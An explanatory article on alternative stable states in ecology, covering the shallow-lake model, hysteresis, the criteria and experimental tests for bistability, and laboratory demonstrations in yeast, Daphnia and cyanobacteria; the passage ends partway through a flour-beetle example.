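# Testing for Alternative Stable States: Ecological Evidence and Claims of AI Tipping Points

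## What are alternative stable states?

Alternative stable states are two or more conditions in which a system can persist under the same external conditions. The idea comes from ecology, where the standard example is a shallow lake. With the same amount of nutrient washing in from the surrounding land, the lake can be clear and full of submerged plants in some years, and murky with algae and nearly without plants in others. Either state tends to continue once it has set in. Ecologists call a system with two such states bistable. Bistability matters to them because a small disturbance can change such a system a great deal, and the change can remain after the disturbance ends.

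Lake Krankesjön in southern Sweden switched between clear and turbid water several times over 40 to 50 years without much change in its external nutrient load, according to *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues, 1993). The lake turned turbid in the early 1970s, after its water level rose, and low water in 1985 and 1986 seems to have started the switch back to clear water.

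The phosphorus in the water did change, so "the same nutrient load" needs explaining. Hargeby, Blindow and Andersson (2007), in *Long-term patterns of shifts between clear and turbid states*, report that the phosphorus concentration halved in Krankesjön when the lake cleared, and doubled in Lake Tåkern, another Swedish lake, when it turned turbid in 1995. The load is a driver, an external condition that affects the lake but is not affected by it, at least on the timescale of interest. The phosphorus in the water is a state variable, which changes through the lake's own dynamics as algae, plants and mud move it around. A lake can therefore have quite different phosphorus concentrations in two different states under the same load.

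Positive feedback, in which a change promotes further change in the same direction, maintains each state. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how this works in lakes. Submerged plants hold down the sediment, take up nutrients, and shelter *Daphnia*, a water flea that eats algae, from fish. This clears the water, which lets in the light the plants need. Without plants, fish eat the *Daphnia* and stir up the mud as they feed, and the bottom gets too dark for plants to return.

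Researchers still dispute how many lakes work like this. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) count shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates, but they also cite work in which algae simply increase in proportion to nutrients over several years. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title using data from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States.

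### The lake as an equation

Stephen Carpenter, Donald Ludwig and William Brock published the usual lake model in 1999, as part of a study of how much phosphorus a lake should receive. It has one state variable and one driver. With the recycling term scaled to a maximum of 1, it reads:

dx/dt = a − bx + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

Here x is the nutrient in the water and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The load, a, is the steady input of nutrient. The term bx is the loss through outflow and sinking particles, which is proportional to x at the rate b. The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water, which creates the feedback. Recycling is only 0.004 at x = 0.5, reaches half its maximum at x = 1, and levels off near its maximum of 1 soon after. The high power makes the rise steep, to represent how heavy algal growth leaves the bottom water short of oxygen,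 which causes the sediment to release phosphorus.

With b = 1 and a = 0.5, a lake that starts at x = 0.8 gains 0.5 from the load and 0.14 from recycling, and loses 0.8. The nutrient level therefore falls until gains and losses match at about x = 0.50, the clear state. If the same lake starts at x = 1.2, recycling adds 0.81, so the total gain of 1.31 exceeds the loss of 1.2, and x rises until it settles at about 1.45, the turbid state.

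Gains and losses also match at x = 1.00, where 0.5 from the load and 0.5 from recycling equal the loss of 1. This state is unstable. With slightly less nutrient the lake falls to 0.50, and with slightly more it rises to 1.45, so the lake never settles at 1.00. But that value marks the border between two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points that lead to each stable state. From any point below 1.00 the lake ends up clear, and from any point above it the lake ends up turbid.

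Positive feedback alone does not produce this. Recycling must somewhere rise faster with x than losses do, a condition that Scheffer and colleagues state for the general form of the model. In the example recycling rises by up to about 2.03 for each unit of x, against 1 for losses, so the condition holds comfortably. (With b above 2.03 the feedback would still be there, but the lake would have a single state at every load.)

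The states for a few loads, still with b = 1, are these:

| Load (a) | Clear state | Unstable state | Turbid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | none | none | 1.68 |

Suppose the load on a clear lake rises slowly enough that the lake has time to settle. Between a = 0.3 and a = 0.6, the nutrient in the water rises roughly in step with the load, while the unstable state moves down toward the clear one. The two states meet near a = 0.66, at about x = 0.77, and both vanish. This point is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Just past it, gains exceed losses up to about x = 1.64, so the lake jumps to that level.

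Cutting the load back to 0.65 does not undo the jump, because the turbid state also exists at that load. The water gets somewhat less turbid as the load falls further, but the lake returns to the clear state only near a = 0.39, where the turbid state meets the unstable one at a second fold. The gap between the two switching points, 0.66 as the load rises and 0.39 as it falls, is called hysteresis. The term comes from work on magnetised iron, whose magnetisation also flips at different field strengths depending on whether the field is increasing or decreasing.

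On a graph with the load on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis, these states form an S-shaped curve. The lower arm rises gently to the right until the fold at a load of 0.66. The curve then turns back and climbs to the left until the fold at 0.39, where it turns again and the upper arm continues to the right. The section between the folds is the unstable state. A vertical line crosses the curve three times between the two folds and once outside them.

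If the load changes faster than the lake can respond, the lake lags behind in both directions, and its path forms a loop even if there is only one stable state. Scheffer and Carpenter warn about this in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (2003). True hysteresis is the gap between the two paths that remains however slowly the driver changes. Shagawa Lake in Minnesota shows how hard it can be to tell hysteresis from lag. A new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering from outside by 80% in 1973, yet by 1981 phosphorus from the sediment was still keeping oxygen out of the bottom water, according to a case summary by Jacqui Meyers. Eight years without recovery would fit hysteresis, but it would also fit sediment that needs more time to release its stored phosphorus.

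### Two ways to change state

A disturbance to x can move a lake from clear to turbid without any change in the load. At a = 0.5, the clear lake sits at 0.50 and the border between the basins is at 1.00. A disturbance that adds 0.3 will fade, while one that adds 0.6 puts the lake in the other basin, where its own dynamics carry it to 1.45. Lake managers reverse this process by removing a large part of the fish stock once. This clears the water enough for plants to spread, and the plants then complete the shift to clear water. Scheffer and colleagues (1993) describe four well-studied lakes that stayed clear for at least four to five years after such a removal.

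The other way is to change the driver until the lake's current state no longer exists, which happens past a = 0.66. No disturbance is needed, and the final increase in load can be tiny.

Ecologists usually picture this as a ball on a hilly surface. The ball's position is the state of the lake, the valleys are stable states, and the hilltop between them is the unstable state. A disturbance pushes the ball, while a change in the driver reshapes the surface. If the valley under the ball flattens out, the ball rolls away without a push. Krueger and colleagues call a shift noise-induced tipping when fluctuations push the system out of its valley, and bifurcation-induced tipping when the valley disappears.

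Real shifts tend to involve both a changing driver and a disturbance. In the example, the clear state lies 0.50 from the border at a = 0.5 but only 0.28 from it at a = 0.6. Ecologists often call this distance resilience. As it shrinks, a disturbance that would have been harmless at a lower load can cause a shift well before the load reaches the fold. A temporary change in a driver can also cause a shift. Low water lets plants grow in murkier conditions than before, which in the picture temporarily moves the hilltop to the far side of the ball. By the time the water rises again, the plants are established and the ball is in the other valley. This is the preferred explanation for Krankesjön in the 1993 paper, which also notes that the mechanism is hard to reconstruct.

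A state may be called "stable" because the system returns to it quickly after a small disturbance, or because only a large disturbance can push the system out of it. Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, showed that these two properties can differ, using the same lake equation at a load of 0.53. The clear state recovers faster than the turbid one after a very small disturbance, so it is more stable by the standard test. But the clear state sits in a shallower valley, with a climb to the border of 0.036 on their measure of height, compared with 0.047 from the turbid side. When they added random variation to the load, the simulated lake spent more time turbid than clear.

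Disturbance and driver change entered ecology through separate traditions. Population ecologists generally took the environment as fixed and asked which combinations of species could persist in it, and whether adding or removing organisms might shift the community from one combination to another. Ecosystem ecologists asked how a community responds when the nutrient supply, climate or harvest changes. Both traditions describe the same curve, though they can look like two theories and writers from the two sides have sometimes talked past each other. Population ecologists study changes in the community at a single load, which appear as vertical movement on the graph, while ecosystem ecologists follow the community along the curve from left to right as the load increases.

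Whether something counts as a driver or a state variable depends on how fast it changes and whether it responds to the rest of the system. If a fishing fleet takes the same share of the fish every year whatever the stock, fishing is a driver. If the fleet grows when fish are plentiful and shrinks when they are scarce, fishing is a state variable, much like a predator population. Sediment phosphorus is an in-between case. *Time scale of resilience loss* presents a fuller lake model with a separate equation for the sediment, in which phosphorus moves from the water to the sediment at a rate of 0.7 a year, while the sediment loses at most about 0.02 a year to recycling and burial together. The sediment can therefore be treated as fixed over a few summers, as the single equation does, but not over a century.

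Both traditions also need the same thing from an experiment, which is that the new state lasts without continued manipulation. If managers net fish every year to keep a lake clear, then the netting is one of the lake's external conditions. A clear lake with netting and a turbid lake without it are under different conditions, and may have one stable state each. Driver changes call for similar care. A lake that is turbid at a = 0.7 is no evidence of a second state, since the model allows nothing else at that load. The telling observation is a lake that stays turbid after the load has gone back to 0.5, where it was once clear. Waiting matters too: Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for six years after a fish removal before it began to slip back. (How long is long enough, and what else an experimenter must show, took ecologists some time to work out.)

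### Hysteresis and permanent irreversibility

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock distinguished hysteresis from irreversibility, although people sometimes use "hysteresis" to mean that a change is irreversible. In their terms, a lake is reversible if it recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut in phosphorus input, hysteretic if recovery requires an extreme cut for a time, and irreversible if cutting phosphorus input alone cannot restore it.

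In the equation, the loss rate b determines whether the lake is hysteretic or irreversible. With b = 1 it is hysteretic and recovers once the load drops below 0.39. With b = 0.6 the lake turns turbid at a load of about 0.37, and no reduction in load can then restore it. Even at a = 0 there is a turbid state at about x = 1.63, because recycling alone replaces all the phosphorus the lake loses. The lake becomes irreversible when b is below about 0.69, because the second fold then lies at a negative load, which is impossible.

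Even this kind of irreversibility means only that reducing the phosphorus load can't restore the lake. At b = 0.6 and zero load, the border is at about x = 1.08, so a disturbance large enough to push the lake below it would still restore it. Managers can also bind the phosphorus in the sediment or dig it out. The model also assumes that the sediment's phosphorus store never runs down, whereas real stores slowly do.

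### Stable does not mean constant

Seasons and weather move a real lake away from a fixed value such as x = 0.50, and populations can fluctuate even without outside influence. A predator and its prey may settle into a cycle in which both populations rise and fall indefinitely. If the system returns to that cycle after a disturbance, the cycle is stable in the sense used here. Mathematicians call anything a system settles into an attractor, whether it is a fixed value, a cycle or bounded chaotic fluctuations, and a system can have two attractors of any of these kinds. Because ecosystems can fluctuate in these ways, Scheffer and Carpenter prefer the term "regimes" to "stable states".

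Some lakes alternate between clear and turbid water at regular intervals without being bistable. Plants keep the water clear for some years, but they also help nutrients build up, until the sediment releases enough phosphorus to end the plants' dominance. Such a lake has only one attractor, the cycle itself, which it reaches whether it starts clear or turbid. Krankesjön may be partly a lake of this sort. Hargeby and colleagues found that phosphorus in its water had been rising again in the decade before they wrote, and they suspect that slow internal changes weaken the clear state until even a small disturbance can end it. They could not rule out outside causes.

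### Where the idea came from

The population geneticist Richard Lewontin raised the possibility of alternative stable states in *The Meaning of Stability* (1969). He pointed out that a community described by nonlinear equations can have several stable points with every species present, so its return from a small disturbance does not show that it would return from a large one. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling emphasized resilience, meaning how much disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different state. Robert May added the effects of a changing environment in a 1977 *Nature* article on thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems. This work was largely theoretical. The first experiments that ecologists offered as examples drew strong criticism, and Scheffer and colleagues wrote in 2001 that such shifts had seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in nature.

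## What evidence is needed to demonstrate them?

In one of the early experiments, the marine ecologist John Sutherland hung tiles under a dock in Beaufort, North Carolina, in the early 1970s to watch barnacles, sponges, sea squirts and other attached animals colonise them. Tiles submerged in different months ended up with entirely different animals, and so did tiles submerged in the same month of different years. Larvae settled readily on new tiles but not on older ones nearby, where adults of other species already took up the space. In *Historical Events Can Influence Community Structure*, Sutherland (1989) recalls a colleague telling him that he had found alternate steady states and should read Lewontin. Sutherland published the results in 1974 as evidence of multiple stable points.

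Nine years later, Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa reviewed the published examples, including this one, and concluded that nobody had yet documented multiple stable states. Their objections became the criteria that most ecologists have used since.

### Connell and Sousa's criteria

Connell and Sousa required that the contrasting states occur in the same environment. Otherwise, any two habitats with different inhabitants would count as bistable. In the Gulf of Maine, for instance, some stretches of rocky shore have mussels and others have a brown seaweed, *Ascophyllum*. One team cleared patches of both, and after two and a half years neither community had grown back. But at this team's sites, on the open coast and in tidal rivers, mussels dominate in fast water and the seaweed dominates in slow water, so each place may have only one stable community. Knowlton (2004), in *Multiple "stable" states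 and the conservation of marine ecosystems*, adds that another team saw no such habitat difference in sheltered bays, and suggests that either community might persist there at intermediate flow. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2004), in *Detection of alternative stable states in marine communities*, write that twenty years of marine tests produced mixed results and conflicting interpretations.

The other requirement was that each state maintain itself through at least one complete turnover, in which all the original individuals die and others replace them. Turnover matters because long-lived organisms can occupy a site for years without being able to reproduce there. Sutherland's tile communities did not meet this requirement, because the first settlers kept others out while they lived but nothing ensured that their own species would replace them.

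Robert Paine's well-known starfish experiment has the same weakness. He removed the starfish from a stretch of shore, and mussels spread and grew. The mussels were still there 15 years after the removals ended, but the population was old and its edges were shrinking. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, explain that removing the starfish had let a generation of mussels reach sizes they rarely reach when starfish are present. Once the starfish were back, no new mussels could grow up to replace the large ones.

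To apply the turnover criterion, Schröder and colleagues took the length of time that researchers observed a system after the manipulation ended and divided it by the life span of the system's longest-lived species. A value of 1 or more counts as a complete turnover. They often had to estimate life spans from general knowledge about a group of species, so values close to 1 are uncertain. One turnover is a minimum and may not rule out a long transient, a state that lasts a long time but eventually changes without any change in the driver. In one laboratory culture of moths, wasps and a virus, an irregular pattern lasted about eight turnovers, but a simulation suggested that it might still be a long transient.

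Connell and Sousa also rejected states that last only as long as people keep intervening. Kelp forests and "urchin barrens", where sea urchins have grazed the rock bare, were an early proposed example of alternative states. Knowlton notes that the barrens probably persist only where people hunt sea otters, which eat urchins. Hunting is then a driver that differs between the two states, like the yearly netting of fish in a lake.

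### What counts as the same environment?

Charles Peterson objected in 1984 that a strict reading of the same-environment criterion might rule out alternative stable states altogether, because organisms change their surroundings. Ghost shrimp do better in coarse sediment, and their burrowing makes sediment coarser. Suppose that shrimp settle on one patch of mud and clams on an identical patch next to it. A few years later the patches differ in grain size, so under a strict reading the two communities live in different environments and fail the criterion. Clear and turbid lakes would also fail, since they differ in how much light reaches the bottom. *Methods and metaphors in community ecology*, a philosophical article on ecological stability, recommends as a rule of thumb suspicion of any definition that settles an important empirical question in advance, which supports Peterson's objection.

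Ecologists came to accept Peterson's point, but it lets anyone who finds different communities on different ground claim that the organisms made the ground different. Sousa and Connell replied to Peterson in 1985, and Schröder and colleagues conclude from the exchange that such cases need an extra experiment to separate cause from consequence. For the shrimp, a researcher would have to show that their burrowing coarsens the sediment. Peterson's own standard addresses this problem more directly, because he wanted experimenters to show that the same site can come to hold either community.

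In 1990, Sutherland turned to how to judge disturbances. In his 1989 account, a community is only "conditionally stable" because it persists through some disturbances, protected by competition or predation, but gives way to others. On this account, larvae that reach a crowded tile and find no room are a disturbance that the community has resisted. But nothing visible happened to the tile, and Schröder and colleagues require a disturbance to have at least a noticeable effect. Their requirement seems right for testing bistability, since a system that has never moved gives no evidence of whether it would return. Sutherland also treated the loss of an important predator as part of a community's history, whereas Connell and Sousa would ask whether people were still keeping the predator away. Knowlton mentions Sutherland's dissent but reports that ecologists generally came to require persistence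 both over several generations and after the disturbance has ended.

As a working rule, Schröder and colleagues treat any factor that the system affects as part of the system, so two states can differ in it and still count as alternative stable states. Researchers can treat such a factor as external, however, if it changes very slowly compared with the state variable, as phosphorus in lake sediment does.

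Treating the slow factor as constant can lead to mistakes. Scheffer and Carpenter give the example of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers in sudden outbreaks, after which the trees slowly regrow their foliage. If the amount of foliage is held fixed, the insect population can appear to have two stable states, one low and one high. Over a longer period, the foliage changes and the system cycles between them.

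### Four conclusive tests

Schröder and colleagues distinguished four kinds of experiment that can settle whether a system is bistable, if researchers carry them out properly. (They judged 14 of the 35 experiments they found unable to settle it, mostly because they were too short.)

To test for discontinuity, an experimenter slowly raises the driver until the system shifts, then lowers it until the system shifts back. For the model lake with b = 1, the shifts would come at a load of about 0.66 on the way up and 0.39 on the way down. The driver has to go clearly past each threshold, because at the threshold itself the rate of change is zero and the system may stay where it is. The experimenter does not need to find both thresholds. If the lake remains turbid after the load has dropped well below the value at which it turned turbid, the two thresholds must differ. If both shifts happen at the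 same load, however slowly the load changes, the lake is not bistable over the range tested.

The most common mistake is to change the driver so fast that lag looks like hysteresis. A lake without recycling, dx/dt = a − x, has one stable state at every load. If the load rises steadily at a rate r, the nutrient level lags r below the value at which it would settle, and if the load falls at the same rate, it stays r above that value. The two paths are therefore 2r apart. Running the test at two speeds is a simple way to distinguish lag from hysteresis, because halving the speed halves this gap, while the gap between 0.66 and 0.39 in the bistable lake would remain.

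Some researchers have instead kept separate tanks at different nutrient levels. This can't reveal hysteresis, because each tank's conditions change in one direction at most, so it never has the chance to shift back. In the field, the choice of driver can also be a problem. Scheffer and Carpenter give Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands as an example of hysteresis. Its cover of stoneworts, which are plant-like algae, followed one path as the phosphorus concentration rose and another as it fell. But the lake itself partly determines that concentration, as in Krankesjön, so plotting stonewort cover against it may be plotting one part of the system against another. Schröder and colleagues allow such a stand-in for the driver only if the system affects it weakly and outside factors control it more.

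To test for non-recovery, the experimenter changes the state variable without changing the driver, for example by removing fish or clearing a patch of seaweed, then stops intervening and waits. A bistable system can remain in the new state for longer than a full turnover. A return to the old state is evidence against bistability, at least under those conditions and for a disturbance of that size.

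The usual mistake in testing for alternative stable states is to stop observing too early. In one grassland that had turned to shrubs, grass had not recovered on land fenced against cattle for 20 years, but it had recovered on land fenced for 39 years. The longest-lived plants there live for about four decades, so 20 years was only about half the time needed for the plants to turn over once. Researchers who stopped at 20 years might have mistaken the shrubland for a second stable state.

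A good experiment also includes clearings of several sizes, because organisms from the surrounding area can quickly fill a small clearing, while a large one may stay open long enough for other species to take over. Isolation can falsely suggest an alternative stable state, since a closed tank may fail to recover only because the lost species cannot return. Scheffer and Carpenter warn experimenters not to prevent that return.

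In a test for divergence, the experimenter starts several copies of a system from different points under identical conditions. The copies may begin with different proportions of the same species, or receive the species in different orders. If they settle into different states, the starting point determined the outcome. If they all converge on one state, that is evidence against bistability, but only if the starting points were far enough apart to fall in both basins and the conditions were in the range where two states could exist. In one experiment with ponds of snails and predatory insects, the outcome depended on the starting numbers only when the ponds' productivity was intermediate.

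These tests also often end too early. Two experiments with *Daphnia* and algae ended after 15 and 20 days, although the *Daphnia* species involved can live for more than 40 days. Experiments that vary the order in which species arrive must also give every species a chance to invade each final community. One culture of protozoa looked like an alternative state, but it was not stable because a predator could still invade it later. A thorough check requires testing each possible community against each species missing from it, which soon becomes impractical because ten species can form more than a thousand combinations.

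Random divergence is a fourth kind of evidence. The experimenter treats every copy of the system identically, and small chance differences lead some copies to one state and some to another. A bistable system should produce a few distinct outcomes that recur across the copies and last for a turnover. If all the copies end up alike, or their differences fade within a turnover, the test provides no evidence of a second state. Sutherland's tile experiment was in effect such a test, and its result was negative.

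Ordinary variation is easy to mistake for alternative states. If chance has a strong effect, copies may fluctuate so much that no basins can be distinguished. Chaotic fluctuations can also make identical copies differ, but Schröder and colleagues argue that each copy would then follow its own path instead of falling into one of a few repeatable patterns. Even a clear result provides little evidence about the cause. For example, in one study newly dug ponds developed different plankton, but the researchers could not control which species arrived in which pond, and they watched for only a year.

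A negative result in any of these tests applies only to the conditions and disturbances tested. Scheffer and Carpenter note that ruling out alternative states completely would require showing that the system reaches the same regime from every possible starting point, which is very difficult. They therefore question whether the burden of proof should fall on people who claim that alternative states exist, since wrongly assuming that there are none could lead managers to think that pollution is easy to reverse. Schröder and colleagues place the burden on whoever studies a given system, because experiments have found some systems with two stable states and others with only one. Planning for a shift that nobody has demonstrated may well be prudent, but the potential harm from ignoring it is not evidence that a particular lake has two stable states.

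### Four weaker signs

Experiments are often impossible on the scale of an ocean or a forest, so researchers look for patterns in field data. Bistable systems can produce abrupt shifts over time and sharp boundaries between neighbouring sites. They can also produce a two-peaked distribution, in which most sites are in one state or the other. A fourth pattern is a dual response, in which two groups of sites have different relationships to the same driver. But all four patterns can also occur in systems that are not bistable.

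An apparent jump between two stable states may have another explanation, such as a driver that changed suddenly or has a two-peaked distribution across sites. It may also be a steep monostable response, in which a system with only one stable state for each driver value changes rapidly but continuously over a small range of the driver. The lake equation can produce this when b is just above 2.03. With b = 2.1, raising the load by less than 4%, from 1.57 to 1.63, moves the stable state from about 0.85 to 1.10, an increase of 30%. In yearly measurements this could look like a jump between two states, although reducing the load to 1.57 would fully reverse it.

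An abrupt shift can also be part of a slow cycle. Researchers often cited sudden changes in the North Pacific as regime shifts, but longer records suggest they were part of a regular fluctuation over decades. Sharp boundaries may result from an unmeasured difference in the ground or water, as with the mussels and seaweed.

Dual responses add some information because they relate the state to a driver. In Scheffer and Carpenter's example, shallow lakes dominated by cyanobacteria are shadier at a given phosphorus concentration than lakes dominated by other algae. But some other difference between the lakes, such as depth, could create the two groups. The absence of a pattern is also weak evidence, because tests for two peaks often miss them in small datasets.

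### Feedbacks and models

Demonstrating a positive feedback does not establish alternative stable states, although some researchers have argued for them this way. Other processes may outweigh the feedback, as in the lake equation with a high loss rate. For example, many species have an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when their population is sparse, perhaps because they struggle to find mates. If fewer eggs are fertilised in a sparse population but the surviving young have more food, the population may still grow at every density. The Allee effect can create a second state only if it reduces the growth of the whole population.

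A feedback too weak to create a second stable state can still slow recovery greatly. In the example with b = 2.1, the lake has only one stable state, and a small disturbance fades at a rate equal to 2.1 minus the slope of the recycling curve. At a load of about 1.60, that slope is 2.03, so the lake recovers at a rate of 0.07, about 30 times more slowly than it would without the feedback.

The sea urchin *Diadema* may be a real case of alternative stable states. Disease killed more than 95% of these urchins across most of the Caribbean in the early 1980s, and they hardly recovered for about two decades. The seaweed that grew in their absence hinders young urchins from settling, which is a positive feedback. Knowlton thinks this feedback could have kept the urchins in a second stable state, or could just have made a steady recovery too slow to notice at first. She also thinks the data needed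 to decide between these explanations may never exist.

A mechanistic model, built from the processes that cause change, can show whether the feedbacks and everything that works against them together produce two stable states. It can also help researchers choose which driver values to test and how long to wait. In an Arctic salt marsh that geese had grazed bare, plots fenced against geese had not regrown after 13 years. Schröder and colleagues accepted this as evidence of alternative states partly because other researchers had demonstrated the feedback and built a simulation of the marsh that had two stable states.

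Petraitis and Hoffman (2010), in *Multiple stable states and relationship between thresholds*, used simple models to show that hysteresis-like behaviour can occur in linear systems, and that multiple stable states can occur without a threshold in any of the underlying processes. Looking for thresholds in single processes could therefore suggest multiple stable states where there are none, or miss them where they exist.

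A model shows only what would happen if its assumptions were true, and simple models leave out a lot. Large simulations include more but cannot be fully validated. Scheffer and Carpenter recommend using different kinds of models in parallel and placing more confidence in results on which independent models agree. They still regard models as inconclusive without experiments.

The table sets out each type of evidence with the main rival explanations that remain.

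| Evidence | What it shows | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt shift over time | The state changed quickly | A sudden change in the driver, a steep monostable response, or a slow cycle |
| Sharp spatial boundary | Neighbouring sites are in very different states | An unmeasured difference in the environment, or a steep monostable response |
| Two-peaked distribution | Intermediate states are rare | A two-peaked driver, or a steep monostable response |
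| Dual response | Two groups of sites relate differently to the same driver | Another driver that separates the groups |
| One positive feedback | A process that could help maintain a state | Stronger opposing processes, so that the feedback only slows recovery |
| Mechanistic model | The assumed processes could produce two stable states | Missing processes or wrong parameter values |
| Test for discontinuity | The system shifts forward and back at different driver values | Lag, if the driver moved too fast |
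| Test for non-recovery | A temporary disturbance has a lasting effect | Slow recovery, or isolation that keeps lost species out |
| Test for divergence | The starting point affects the outcome | A long transient, or a community that missing species could still invade |
| Random divergence | Identical copies reach different states | Chaos, strong random variation, or uncontrolled differences between copies |

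## What does a successful laboratory demonstration look like?

Schröder and colleagues reviewed 35 experiments in 2005 and found only one conclusive test for discontinuity. Zamamiri, Birol and Hjortsø (2001) reported that test in *Multiple stable states and hysteresis in continuous, oscillating cultures of budding yeast*. They grew baker's yeast in a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh nutrient solution at a steady rate while culture flows out at the same rate. The dilution rate is the flow per hour divided by the volume of the culture. It is a driver in the strict sense because a pump sets it and the yeast cannot change it.

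A culture of this kind can be steady, or it can oscillate on its own, with many of the cells growing and dividing in step. Zamamiri and colleagues brought cultures to the same dilution rate by changing the flow slowly, but at different speeds. The cultures ended up in three different states, two oscillating and one steady. According to Schröder and colleagues, a culture that had shifted as the dilution rate changed did not shift back when the rate returned to the value where the shift had happened. The new state lasted for the 50 hours of observation. That was five vessel turnovers of 10 hours each, enough to wash out all but about 0.7% of the original cells in a well-mixed vessel.

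The outcome depended on how fast the flow changed, probably because the speed decided which basin the culture was in when the flow settled. Lag is a less likely explanation because it fades once the driver stops moving, and these differences lasted while the dilution rate was constant. The researchers never took the dilution rate past the upper threshold, so they crossed only one side of the hysteresis loop. Schröder and colleagues had a minor reservation but accepted the result, since one threshold is enough for this test.

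The yeast also passed the test for non-recovery. When the researchers added separately grown cells that were out of step with the rest, the oscillation stopped, and it had not returned after 80 hours, or 12 turnovers. They also let yeast grow in a closed vessel and switched on the flow at different stages of growth. All of these cultures began to oscillate. Their starting points were probably all in the same basin, so this result on its own would have looked like evidence for a single stable state.

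### A measured boundary between survival and extinction

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) used the same species to study a collapse to extinction. Yeast break down sucrose outside their cells, so each cell also feeds on sugar that its neighbours have released. A sparse culture has little of this shared sugar, so the cells multiplied about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, which is an Allee effect. At high densities, competition for food slowed them down again.

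Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium and discarded the rest, which acted like a death rate. The driver was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, one cell in 750 went into the new medium, so a population had to double about 9.6 times a day to maintain its numbers. At 1,400, it had to double about 10.5 times.

Let G(n) be the factor by which a population of density n multiplies in a day, and D the dilution factor. Then:

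density after one day = n × G(n) / D

The density stays the same from one transfer to the next when G(n) = D. Because G is highest at intermediate densities, this can happen at two densities for the same D. The higher density is stable because a population slightly above it grows less than D-fold and shrinks back, while one slightly below it grows more than D-fold and recovers. The lower density is the boundary between survival and extinction, because a population slightly below it can't replace its losses and dies out. As D rises, the two densities move toward each other until they meet at the peak of G, which is the fold. Beyond the fold, no population can replace the cells it loses at each transfer.

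To measure this, Dai and colleagues started cultures at a wide range of densities under eight dilution factors and followed them for six days. At a factor of 250, every population survived. At factors from 500 to 1,600, dense populations settled at a stable level and sparse ones died out. At higher factors, all populations died out. The boundary density between survival and extinction rose with the dilution factor while the stable density fell, as the equation requires.

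This meets the test for divergence. It also meets the test for random divergence, since some replicate populations that started near the boundary survived and others died out. To test for non-recovery, the researchers let populations settle for four days and then exposed them to 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher factors, which were closer to the boundary, went extinct. Six days is long enough because, at a dilution factor of 750, fewer than two in a million of the original cells remain after two transfers.

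An empty culture stays empty under any conditions, so its emptiness alone does not show that extinction is a stable state. Schröder and colleagues accept the absence of a species as stable only if something in the system, such as an Allee effect, prevents its return. The sparse cultures are evidence of such a barrier, because they died out even though they contained living yeast and fresh food. At a factor of 250, a few cells were enough to start a population, so extinction was not stable there.

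The experiment did not test for discontinuity. Each culture stayed at one dilution factor, so none went past the fold and back, and the researchers estimated the fold's exact position by fitting a curve to their measurements. Their results suggest that if someone lowered the dilution factor after a collapse while adding a few cells each day, the population would return only once the factor fell to somewhere between 500 and 250, far below the factor at which it had collapsed.

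### Collapse without a fold

A population can also collapse without having two stable states. In 2010 John Drake and Blaine Griffen published an experiment in which *Daphnia* populations declined to extinction as their environment deteriorated. Dai and colleagues think that these populations probably went through a transcritical bifurcation, in which a stable state shrinks until it merges with extinction. A simple example is:

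dn/dt = rn − n²

Here n is the number of animals in suitable units, and r is the growth rate of a very small population, which falls as conditions get worse. The population settles at 0.5 when r is 0.5 and at 0.1 when r is 0.1. When r is zero or below, it dies out. The settled population size changes without a jump, and each value of r has only one stable state. If conditions improve, a few returning animals can restart the population as soon as r is above zero, but sparse yeast would still die out over a wide range of dilution factors.

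Other *Daphnia* experiments did find alternative states, so the outcome depends on the set-up as well as the animal. Schröder and colleagues list one by McCauley and colleagues (1999), in which identically treated cultures of *Daphnia* and algae fell into two different kinds of population cycle. The team watched them for about 90 days, longer than this species' maximum lifespan of 54 days. In a similar experiment from 2001, some tanks had many *Daphnia* and few algae for 100 days or more, while others had the reverse for as long. Both experiments meet the test for random divergence.

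Cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, are a better candidate for a fold. Strong light damages them, but a dense population shades itself. If the population thins out, the remaining cells get more light and suffer more damage. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Veraart, Faassen and colleagues used such a culture to test whether recovery from small disturbances slows as a tipping point approaches. Small disturbances can only show how the population behaves within its current basin, so this was not one of the four tests for alternative states. Dai and colleagues add that a model had predicted the fold and that the experiment did not locate it directly.

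A later experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015), addressed this weakness. It reports hysteresis between alternative stable states in light-stressed cyanobacteria, the result sought in a test for discontinuity. It also claims that earlier work had demonstrated hysteresis unambiguously only within cells or their metabolism. Schröder and colleagues had counted the chemostat yeast as an ecological system, so the two papers seem to differ on what qualifies as one. The yeast population survived in all its states, which differed in how the cells behaved, while the cyanobacteria experiment concerned the population itself.

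### Cultures and animals that diverge by chance

Henson, Costantino and colleagues (2002), in *Basins of attraction*, reanalysed an experiment on flour beetles that Jillson published in 1980. Jillson kept 12 cultures in milk bottles for 70 weeks and counted the larvae, pupae and adults every two weeks. Each culture started with 75 small larvae and 30 adults in 20 grams of food, mostly flour. After week 18, six cultures stayed on 20 grams, while the other six alternated between 32 grams for two counting periods and 8 grams for the next two. The amount of food matters because the beetles eat their own eggs and pupae, and they eat more of them in a small volume of flour.

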